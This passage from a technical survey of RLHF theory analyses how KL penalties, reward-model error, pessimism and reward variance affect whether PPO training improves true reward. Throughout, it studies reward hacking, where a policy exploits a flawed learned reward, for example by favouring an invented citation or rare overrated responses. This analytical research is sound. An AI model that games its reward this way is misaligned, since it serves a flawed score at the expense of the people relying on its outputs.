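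For a language model, any exact wording of a long response has a tiny probability, so the bound is useless when applied to a single best response. It is more useful when applied to a set G of good responses, all with reward within τ of the best. Restricting the reference policy to G gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(G)), so the KL penalty reduces the reward by at most τ + β log(1/π_ref(G)).

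To bound the loss of true reward for π̂, add this price to the loss from reward error. Ignoring τ and writing ℓ for log(1/π_ref(G)), the total is at most

βℓ + ε²/(2β).

The total is smallest at β = ε/√(2ℓ), where it equals ε√(2ℓ). This is proportional to ε again, so the fourfold gain disappears once β is tuned for true reward. The total is below 2ε only if the reference policy gives good responses a probability of more than e⁻², or about 14%. For ε = 0.05, the total is 0.074 if that probability is one third and 0.15 if it is 1%, compared with 0.10 for the unpenalised bound.

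A large β can also make the ε²/(2β) bound small for a useless reward model. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model that scores every response 0.5 has an ε of at most 0.5. At β = 5, its loss is at most 0.025, even though the policy it produces is the reference policy.

### How many judgements the penalty saves

The quadratic bound also affects how much human feedback is needed to come within τ of the penalised optimum. With n judgements, the error in the estimated reward typically shrinks as 1/√n. If the loss is proportional to that error, coming within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² judgements. Under the quadratic bound, where the loss is proportional to the squared error divided by β, it takes on the order of 1/(βτ). For τ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the quadratic bound lowers the requirement from a million judgements to ten thousand.

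Zhao and colleagues prove a rate of 1/(βτ) for RLHF. Earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, had the penalty in the objective but still gave 1/τ². Their method has two stages:

1. Collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy until r̂ is within about β of r\* everywhere, then compute the best penalised policy for r̂.
2. Collect comparisons of that policy's responses, refit r̂ to all the data, and compute the best penalised policy again.

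The first stage takes a number of comparisons proportional to D²/β², which does not grow as τ shrinks. The coefficient D measures coverage. If D is small, a reward model that is accurate on average for the reference policy's responses cannot be far wrong on any other response. The second stage takes on the order of 1/(βτ) comparisons. Both counts include a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because when two responses have very different scores, the better one nearly always wins and the comparison provides little information.

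They also prove that, for small τ, any method in general needs at least the smaller of 1/(βτ) and 1/τ² comparisons, up to factors that do not depend on τ or β. The theorem assumes that someone can compute the best penalised policy exactly, so it leaves out PPO's optimisation gap.

In theory for unpenalised problems, algorithms usually raise uncertain reward estimates to encourage exploration, or lower them for safety when the data are fixed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither adjustment is necessary with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each response a probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Data from the reference policy therefore cover all candidates to some degree. The paper's bounds contain the factor e^(1/β), which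 is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, so the guarantee has little value for weak penalties.

In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) avoid the exponential factor by lowering uncertain reward estimates. They study a fixed dataset of n noisy reward measurements and assume that each response to each prompt has its own unknown reward. The loss falls as 1/(βn) under a strong penalty and as 1/√n under a weak one, and they prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors. Both rates worsen as the number of prompts and possible responses grows. That number is enormous for a language model, but a reward model that generalises between responses could avoid this dependence.

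The fast rates share the limitation of the ε²/(2β) bound. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that chooses its own samples over T rounds. Under a strong penalty, the learner's total penalised loss grows only as log²T. However, they warn that its total loss of ordinary reward may be far from optimal, because the penalty keeps the learner near the reference policy.

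Liu finds the same trade-off when the rewards are known but the effects of actions must be learned. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(τ max(τ, β)). Reaching the unpenalised optimum requires shrinking β along with τ, so the number of samples is again proportional to 1/τ². The theorem does not directly cover RLHF for language models, where the effect of each token is known but the reward is not.

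### When the reward error has a heavy tail

All these bounds assume a limit on the size of the reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a KL penalty can fail without that limit.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the learned reward has such a distribution over the reference policy's responses. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down the rest to compensate. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average learned reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

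(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r̂ > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

For example, let P(r̂ > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the probability of a response above the threshold rises from one in a billion to 1%, the average learned reward rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average learned reward still rises by 15, but the new probability is 0.001% and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the new probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the gain grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

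Apart from these rare responses, the policy behaves like the reference policy, so the average true reward hardly changes if the true reward is not also heavy-tailed. In the closed form, the same failure appears as an infinite Z for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy.

If the learned reward has a light tail, a small KL divergence cannot raise its average by much. For example, if the reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of d can raise the average by at most √(2d), which is about 0.55 when d = 0.15 and 0.02 when d = 0.0003.

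Kwa and colleagues also show that, with light tails, the best penalised policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. This is easy to check for normal distributions, because the factor exp(r̂/β) splits into exp(r\*/β) and exp(e/β), so the error does not affect how strongly training favours high true reward. The error only adds Var(e)/(2β) to the KL penalty, which matches the variance formula.

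It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true reward. In another of their examples, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. But as β shrinks, training favours responses with large errors, and these all have a true reward of at most 1. The average true reward therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

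The team looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, while its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Outputting the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This suggests these models' errors have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

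Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range rules out unlimited gains, but the range has to be narrow relative to β to stop rare responses from dominating. Under the best penalised policy, a response with reference probability q becomes more likely than all others combined once its score exceeds theirs by about β log(1/q). At β = 0.02, a lead of only 0.41 is enough for a one-in-a-billion response.

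### Does the penalty repair the reward?

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a KL penalty only restricts the optimisation of the same flawed reward. They add that such restrictions can suppress valuable improvement and distract from what the objective should be.

The earlier example with the invented citation supports these claims. The reference policy is again the base model, which produces the invented citation with probability 1/6 and has an average true reward of 0.617. The table gives the best penalised policy for each reward.

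| β | Probability of the invented citation, trained on r̂ | True reward, trained on r̂ | True reward, trained on r\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.598 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.572 | 0.730 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.459 | 0.820 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.276 | 0.879 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

No value of β makes training on r̂ worthwhile in this example. A stronger penalty limits the loss in true reward, but it also limits the gain that a correct reward could have produced. When β is very large, lowering it raises true reward only if the learned and true rewards are positively correlated over the reference policy's responses, and here the correlation is slightly negative.

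The variance bound shows that the penalty changes which errors can do harm, although it doesn't correct any score. Suppose r̂ is wrong by 1 only on responses with a total reference probability of one in a million, and both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the policy could move entirely to those responses, and the 2ε bound allows a loss of 1. At β = 0.2, no policy on the path between π\* and π̂ can give them more than e⁵, or about 148, times their reference probability. The variance of the error is then at most 0.00015, so the loss in penalised reward is at most 0.0004.

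The KL penalty protects against errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which are also the ones that human comparisons are least likely to cover. It gives much less protection against an error on a common response, such as the invented citation, which has a probability of 1/6. The protection also weakens quickly as β falls. In the one-in-a-million case, the bound on the loss is 0.11 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.02 it no longer rules out any loss.

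Wang and colleagues change the reward signal instead. They consider all rewards within a set distance of r̂, any of which could be the true one, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. In practice, they add a bonus to the learned reward during training. Their method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a separate reward model used in place of human judgement, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, the critic-free variant of PPO that their method builds on.

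This correction doesn't add any information about r\* either. As the allowed distance grows, the method's ideal policy approaches a uniform choice among all responses, much as a growing KL penalty moves the policy towards the reference. Both methods hedge against errors in r̂, but neither reveals which scores are wrong.

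## Can training on human preferences make the reward error small enough?

Preference training can make the learned reward accurate on average over the responses that people compared. But the ε in the 2ε bound is the largest error over all responses, including those that nobody compared. A small average error is enough only if the comparisons cover the responses that the trained policy gives, or if the training method avoids responses that the comparisons don't cover.

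### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for linear rewards. Each prompt and response has a fixed vector of d features, φ(x, y), and the true reward is w\*·φ(x, y) for some unknown weights w\*. In a language model, φ can be the final hidden state. Fitting r̂ with the Bradley–Terry loss is then logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey.

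Let ŵ be the weights that minimise the loss on n comparisons. For each pair i, let zᵢ be the error in the score difference, which is r̂(y) − r̂(y′) minus r\*(y) − r\*(y′). With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of zᵢ² ≤ C ( d + log(1/δ) ) / (γ² n),

where C is a universal constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the possible reward differences. The left side is the squared length of ŵ − w\* in a data-weighted norm. In this norm, an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it changes the score differences of pairs that people compared.

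The proof compares two effects of moving the weights away from w\*. The curvature of the loss raises it by at least γ times the squared data-weighted distance. Random variation in the human choices gives the loss a slope at w\*, which can lower it by at most about √(d/n) times the distance. The minimum therefore lies within a data-weighted distance of about √(d/n)/γ from w\*.

This can still require a lot of data. If no two rewards differ by more than 1, γ is about 0.197. For LLaMA 7B, an open language model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.01 only after about a billion comparisons, if we ignore C. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary along far fewer directions, so the requirement may be much lower in practice.

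In the version of the theorem for rankings, n is the number of rankings rather than pairs, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent judgements. Splitting rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, still gives a convergent estimate, but with enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient.

For nonlinear reward models, such as networks trained end to end, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

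### How one unlucky comparison can mislead the policy

The same paper gives an example in which the average error goes to zero but the policy doesn't improve. A single prompt has four responses. Labelers compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if the labeler prefers B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
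| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

B is worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model the labeler prefers B with probability 27%. If the labeler does, maximum likelihood raises the first feature's weight as far as the limit on the size of the weights allows, because no other comparison provides evidence about that weight. The learned rewards in the table are for large n, when many comparisons of A with B have brought the second weight close to its true value of 0.1.

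A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest learned reward, now chooses A and loses 1.0 compared with D. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 for large n, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, although one step of its proof requires n > 500.

Maximum likelihood still satisfies the guarantee. The learned score difference between B and C is wrong by 2.36, but this error affects only one pair in n, so the mean squared error is about 5.6/n, or 0.0006 at n = 10,000.

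### From average error to lost reward

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an inequality that connects the average error to the trained policy. Let e = r̂ − r\* and suppose that the training responses came from the reference policy. The average error under another policy π is then a weighted average under π_ref, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

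| E_π[ e ] | = | E_ref[ (π/π_ref) e ] | ≤ a(π) √E_ref[ e² ], where a(π) = √E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ].

The factor a(π) is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. If prompt frequencies differ between training and deployment, the ratio also includes how much more common each prompt is in deployment.

Pairwise comparisons can control the root-mean-square error in this inequality. If labelers compare two independent responses from π_ref to the same prompt, the mean squared error of the score difference is twice the variance of e for that prompt. If we choose the free constant for each prompt so that e averages to zero, this variance equals the mean squared error of single scores.

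Using the inequality in the first and third lines of the 2ε proof gives

J\*(π_best) − J\*(π) ≤ ( a(π_best) + a(π) ) √E_ref[ e² ] + Δ.

The average error has replaced the uniform error, but this introduces two coverage factors. The factor for the trained policy is hard to control in advance because PPO chooses that policy using r̂, which contains errors.

An example shows how fast the factor can grow. Suppose r̂ is exact except on a set of responses with total reference probability 0.0001, which it overrates by 1. The mean squared error is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01. Suppose also that all true rewards are equal. By the closed form, the best penalised policy for r̂ gives the overrated responses a probability of

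0.0001 e^(1/β) / ( 0.0001 e^(1/β) + 0.9999 ).

| β | Probability of the overrated responses | a(π) | Bound on the average error under π | Actual average error under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.1, the learned reward therefore rises by 0.69 during training while the true reward doesn't change. The inequality is nearly exact here, so the gap between the small error on the data and the large error under the policy doesn't come from a loose bound.

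True reward falls if the overrated responses are also bad. Suppose their true reward is 0 and their learned reward is 1, while all other responses have 0.5 under both. The mean squared error is still 0.0001. At β = 0.05, the policy gives the bad responses a probability of 69%, which lowers true reward by 0.34. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it gives them almost all of its probability, and true reward falls by 0.5.

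Ordinary tests would probably miss such an error. A random sample of 1,000 reference responses has about a 90% chance of containing no overrated ones. The error changes ranking accuracy on random pairs by at most 0.02 percentage points, because at most 0.02% of pairs contain an overrated response.

### When low error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret when the data distribution gives every possible case some probability. They also prove that for any error level, however low, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. The two theorems are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution.

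For single responses, both results have short proofs. Let ā be the average absolute error on the data and q_min the lowest probability of any response under the data distribution. No error can exceed ā/q_min, so the 2ε argument bounds the loss by 2ā/q_min plus the optimisation gap. For the negative result, suppose a bad response has data probability q, and raise its learned score just above all others. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, this adds only about q to the average error, but a perfect optimiser without a KL penalty will always give the bad response.

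The positive result has almost no practical value for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^2349 sequences of 500 tokens, so q_min is at most 10^(−2349). No realistic number of comparisons can bring the average error below that.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain under the kinds of regularisation used in RLHF. With a KL penalty, as before, a response with reference probability q dominates the policy once its learned reward exceeds that of the other responses by more than about β log(1/q). Creating this lead adds at most about q(1 + β log(1/q)) to the average error, which goes to zero as q does. At β = 0.1 and q = one in a million, a lead of 1.4 is enough, and it adds at most about 0.0000024 to the average error.

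Limiting learned scores to between 0 and 1 blocks this construction only for responses with q well below e^(−1/β). That threshold is about 0.000045 at β = 0.1, just below the 0.0001 in the example above. At β = 0.02 it is about 2 × 10^(−22), so low that the limit offers little protection.

### Pessimism

Another remedy is to lower the estimated reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. Zhu and colleagues collect all weights w that lie within a distance f of ŵ in the data-weighted norm. They set f to the maximum likelihood error bound, so this set contains the true weights w\* with high probability. They then judge each policy by its lowest score under any weights in the set:

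J_low(π) = min over w of w·( E[φ(x, y)] − v ).

Here v is the feature vector of a common response. Subtracting it matters because we can learn only score differences from comparisons. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them tells us nothing about the first weight, so each score is highly uncertain even though their difference is well known. Measuring scores relative to one of the two responses removes this irrelevant uncertainty.

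The minimum equals the ordinary estimate minus f times an uncertainty term U(π), which is large when few comparisons vary in the direction of E[φ(x, y)] − v. In the four-response example, if v is the features of C, then C's pessimistic score is exactly 0. A's score cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9, because the true weights are in the set, and D's approaches 0.1 as n grows. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses D once n is large enough, and until then it loses at most 0.1 by choosing C.

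The general proof resembles the 2ε argument. Because J_low never exceeds the true score relative to v, the policy cannot gain from overrated responses. The only remaining terms are the underrating of the best policy and the optimisation gap, now measured on J_low:

J\*(π_best) − J\*(π) ≤ 2f U(π_best) + Δ.

The comparisons therefore need to cover only the best policy, not every policy that training might produce. For fixed coverage, the reward-error term falls as √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

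Pessimism also works with a KL penalty. Ji and colleagues cite a bound on the penalised loss of order D² log N / (βn), where N is the number of candidate reward models and D measures how well the data cover the best penalised policy. This bound doesn't grow with the number of possible responses, unlike bounds for learning a separate reward for each response.

Wu and colleagues proved that pessimism isn't necessary under a KL penalty. Their result is consistent with the four-response example because their guarantee depends on data that cover the reference policy's responses. If labelers compared independent draws from a uniform reference policy, one eighth of all comparisons would be between B and C, and the error would shrink to zero as n grew.

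For a neural reward model, nobody can search all weights consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty used for InstructGPT as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The substitute is crude because it penalizes any departure from π_ref, even towards responses whose rewards are known accurately.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. After ordinary preference training, they repeat three steps:

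1. For each prompt, sample several responses from a base policy and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the score of the selected response relative to a response from the reference policy.
3. Keep the Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons low, so that the model doesn't become pessimistic about responses the data support.

On a standard summarisation dataset, best-of-N sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference but generally performed as well as or better than policies from several methods that train directly on preferences. Their theorem covers best-of-N sampling but not PPO, and PPO can find overrated responses that a few samples from the base policy would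 miss.

### Incomplete training and a reward model that cannot fit

So far, the analysis has assumed that reward training reaches the minimum of its loss, ŵ. For linear rewards, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) bound how quickly gradient descent approaches it in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. After t steps on n comparisons, the squared data-weighted distance to ŵ is at most proportional to (1 − 1/n)^t. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 every 10,000 steps, and each step uses the whole dataset. More steps bring the weights closer to ŵ but don't reduce the distance from ŵ to w\*.

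The paper bounds the final policy's loss in penalised true reward by three terms, up to constants:

√(d/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β.

The three terms come from limited data, unfinished reward training and unfinished policy training. The exponent in the middle term may be too large. The theorem bounds the squared error of the weights, so a loss proportional to the error itself would fall only as (1 − 1/n)^(t/2).

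The data term also contains a coverage factor Λ, which depends on the feature direction that the comparisons cover least. In the four-response example, if we ignore directions that no response uses, Λ grows as √n and cancels the improvement from more data. Pessimism avoids this because its uncertainty term depends only on the best policy.

The policy term doesn't apply to PPO because Nika and colleagues use a variant of natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient using the policy's features. They assume that the feature vectors for all pairs of a prompt in the data and a possible response are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs. For PPO, the optimisation gap has to replace the policy term.

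They also consider a true reward that no linear model can match exactly. If the closest linear reward is within ε_app of it everywhere, their theorem adds 2ε_app to the loss. This holds if reward training finds that closest linear reward, but maximum likelihood may choose a different one, as the invented example below shows.

| Response | Features | True reward | Closest linear reward | Reward fitted to the comparisons |
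|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.485 | 0.52 |
| F | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.535 | 0.50 |
| G | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.66 |
| H | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear reward in the fourth column is wrong by at most 0.035, so ε_app is 0.035 and the theorem would bound the resulting loss by 0.07. Suppose labelers compare E with F and F with H an unlimited number of times, but compare no other pairs. Maximum likelihood then fits both true differences perfectly, with weights of 0.2 and 1. These weights give G the highest learned reward, so a policy with a negligible KL penalty chooses G and loses 0.42. A small mismatch on a common response has led to a large error on one that nobody compared, so the term for an imperfect reward class needs a coverage factor too.

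### Which errors more data would reduce

Developers depend on r̂ and also on estimates from a limited number of prompts and responses. Tang and colleagues' main theorem covers these estimates together with the reward error. It concerns a policy's measured score, which is the average learned reward minus the KL penalty over m prompts with K responses each. To reduce noise, developers may clip each log-ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) to between −u and u. This clipping limits the penalty and is separate from PPO's clip range c.

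Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score differs from the true penalised score by at most the sum of four terms.

| Term | Source | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 2βu) √( log(4/δ) / (2m) ) | limited number of prompts | more prompts |
| (1 + 2βu) √( log(4/δ) / (2mK) ) | limited number of responses | more prompts or more responses per prompt |
| a(π) √E_ref[ e² ] | reward error under the new policy | a more accurate r̂, or comparisons closer to the policy's responses |
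| β E_π[ max(\|ℓ\| − u, 0) ] | clipping of the log-ratios | a wider range u |

For example, with 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.1, u = 10 and 95% confidence, the two sampling terms add up to 0.21. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would lower the sum only to 0.14, while ten times as many prompts would lower it to 0.07. For a fixed amount of compute, the bound is smallest with one response per prompt if every response takes the same compute. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the best number is four.

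Widening u makes the KL estimate less biased but noisier. Tang and colleagues show that the best u clips a share of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots. In the example, that share is about 14%, and it falls to 4.4% with ten times as many prompts.

The theorem assumes that nobody chose the policy using the same sample. A second version allows this, and picking the best of M checkpoints adds log M to the logarithm in the sampling terms. Evaluating more checkpoints or prompts doesn't reduce the reward-error term.

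Training on a limited set of prompts also causes an error separate from reward error. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound this error for linear rewards and a KL penalty. If the data cover the features well enough, the loss in penalised reward is at most an optimisation error plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training prompts. They assume that training uses the true rewards, so their theorem does not cover errors in r̂.

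In the rare-overrating example at β = 0.1, no log-ratio exceeds 8.9 in absolute value, so clipping at u = 10 causes no error. Unlimited prompts and responses would also remove both sampling terms, but the reward-error term would still be 0.69. Comparing more reference responses would correct the reward model's mistake only slowly, because just one in 10,000 of them is overrated. The reward model overrates 69% of the trained policy's responses, which is one reason to collect new labels during training.

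## Does a more accurate reward model make PPO faster or its result better?

A more accurate reward model can make PPO slower or its final policy worse. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO's speed depends on how far apart the scores of likely responses are, and its final policy depends mainly on which responses score highest.

### Three kinds of improvement

A better reward model could be one with a smaller reward error ε, a higher ranking accuracy or a larger reward variance. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the current policy is likely to give. For one prompt it is

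v = E[ ( r̂(x, y) − Ĵ )² ],

where y comes from the policy and Ĵ is the policy's average score for that prompt.

These measures are only loosely linked. A reward model correctly orders any pair whose true rewards differ by more than 2ε, because its errors can change the difference by at most 2ε. But perfect accuracy guarantees little about ε or v. For example, if true rewards range from 0 to 1, a model that outputs half the true reward orders every pair correctly, yet its ε is 0.25 and its variance is a quarter of the true reward's.

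### Higher accuracy, worse policy

An invented example with four responses separates accuracy from the outcome. Each reward model spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 1.

| | True reward | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Response b | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Response c | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Response d | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
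| Reward error ε | | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| True reward after perfect optimisation | | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Model 1 makes three mistakes, all among responses that a fully optimised policy never gives. Model 2 makes only two, but one of them is ranking c above a.

The contrast grows with the number of responses. A reward model that puts the best of n responses first and reverses the order of the rest has an accuracy of 2/n. One that puts the worst response first and orders the rest correctly has an accuracy of 1 − 2/n. With 100 responses, the model with 2% accuracy leads PPO to the best response, and the one with 98% accuracy leads it to the worst. Evidence that a retraining method raises ranking accuracy is therefore not enough to show that PPO will end at a better policy.

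Which reward model is better also depends on how far training goes. The next table gives the true reward of the best penalised policy when the reference policy is uniform. The reference policy itself has a true reward of 0.475.

| KL penalty β | Trained on model 1 | Trained on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 0.547 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.421 |

Under a strong penalty, the more accurate model leads to slightly higher true reward because it correctly steers the policy away from d. As the penalty weakens, the true reward of the policy trained with this model peaks and then falls below its starting value.

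### Why low variance slows training

For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each response, squaring and adding the slopes π(y)( r̂(y) − Ĵ ) gives

|∇Ĵ|² = Σ π(y)² ( r̂(y) − Ĵ )² ≤ v,

since π(y)² is at most π(y). If the variance is one in a million, the gradient's length is at most 0.001, however accurate the ranking.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this argument from the gradient at one point to the time that training takes. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps, for any network that produces tokens through a softmax. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. To raise the expected reward for a prompt by a fixed amount, training needs at least

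time ≥ C / ( T² H² v^(1/3) ),

where v is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts, T is the maximum number of tokens, and H is the greatest sensitivity of the network's logits to its parameters during that time. C depends on the desired increase and on β. The bound holds for the learned reward and the true reward alike. A small initial gradient would not be enough to prove it, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient stays small for a while.

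Reducing the variance v by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound only tenfold, but the actual slowdown can be larger. For example, dividing all scores by 1,000 reduces the variance by a factor of a million and raises the bound by a factor of 100. Without a KL penalty, gradient flow then follows the same path 1,000 times more slowly.

Rescaling the scores would undo that slowdown. It is less clear that rescaling helps when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all likely responses and its scores differ widely only for rare ones. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in sampled gradients, and it did not change the trends in their preliminary runs.

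Their theorem gives only a minimum time, so it does not prove that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), on training models to reason about images and text, states a bound in the opposite direction. For REINFORCE, the expected improvement is at least a constant times the reward variance. That constant depends on the policy and can be zero, as in the earlier two-weight example from Jin and colleagues, where the policy with both weights at zero has a reward variance of 0.25 but a gradient of zero.

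### A perfect ranking can be the slower one

Because accuracy and variance are separate properties, Razin and colleagues can construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise true reward by a given amount. This model ranks responses correctly but gives almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. They compare it with a reward model that scores one good response, y, far above all others and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. The second model's accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, yet training with it achieves the same increase in time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the initial probability of y.

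The comparison is about how long it takes to reach a given improvement, not about the final policy. It also assumes a separate logit for every response. Even a time proportional to 1/π(y) would be impractically long when y is one exact wording of a long answer. Real networks generalise between similar answers, which the theorem does not account for.

Another of their theorems shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that often produces the first response learns quickly from the first reward model. It gets almost no signal from the second, because nearly all its samples receive the same low score. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces the second response. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to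 a policy therefore cannot show which one is best for a particular policy.

For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM, an open reward model, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying the share of comparisons that were between the policy's own responses and taking the rest from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and put all scores on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models.

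| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own-response comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% own-response comparisons | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No own-response comparisons | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

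The experiments used RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that has no critic and uses the average score of other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. The squeezed reward raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative correlations are not evidence that accuracy is harmful. They are also largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow.

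Accuracy mattered more later in training. With learned rewards, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model varied with the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate for training with it to produce the highest true reward.

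### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study individual reward errors instead of a single accuracy figure. They ask which responses gain probability during training, again under gradient flow, for a single prompt and a policy that is softmax-linear in fixed features.

If the reward model scores a bad response above the best one, the policy may converge to the bad response. An overrated bad response with only a middling score can still slow the policy's progress toward the best response.

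A reward model's error on a response is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average. PPO lowers the probability of such a response anyway, and how far below the average it scores makes little difference. The exceptions are when the reward model underrates the best response, or when the response's features closely resemble those of high-scoring responses.

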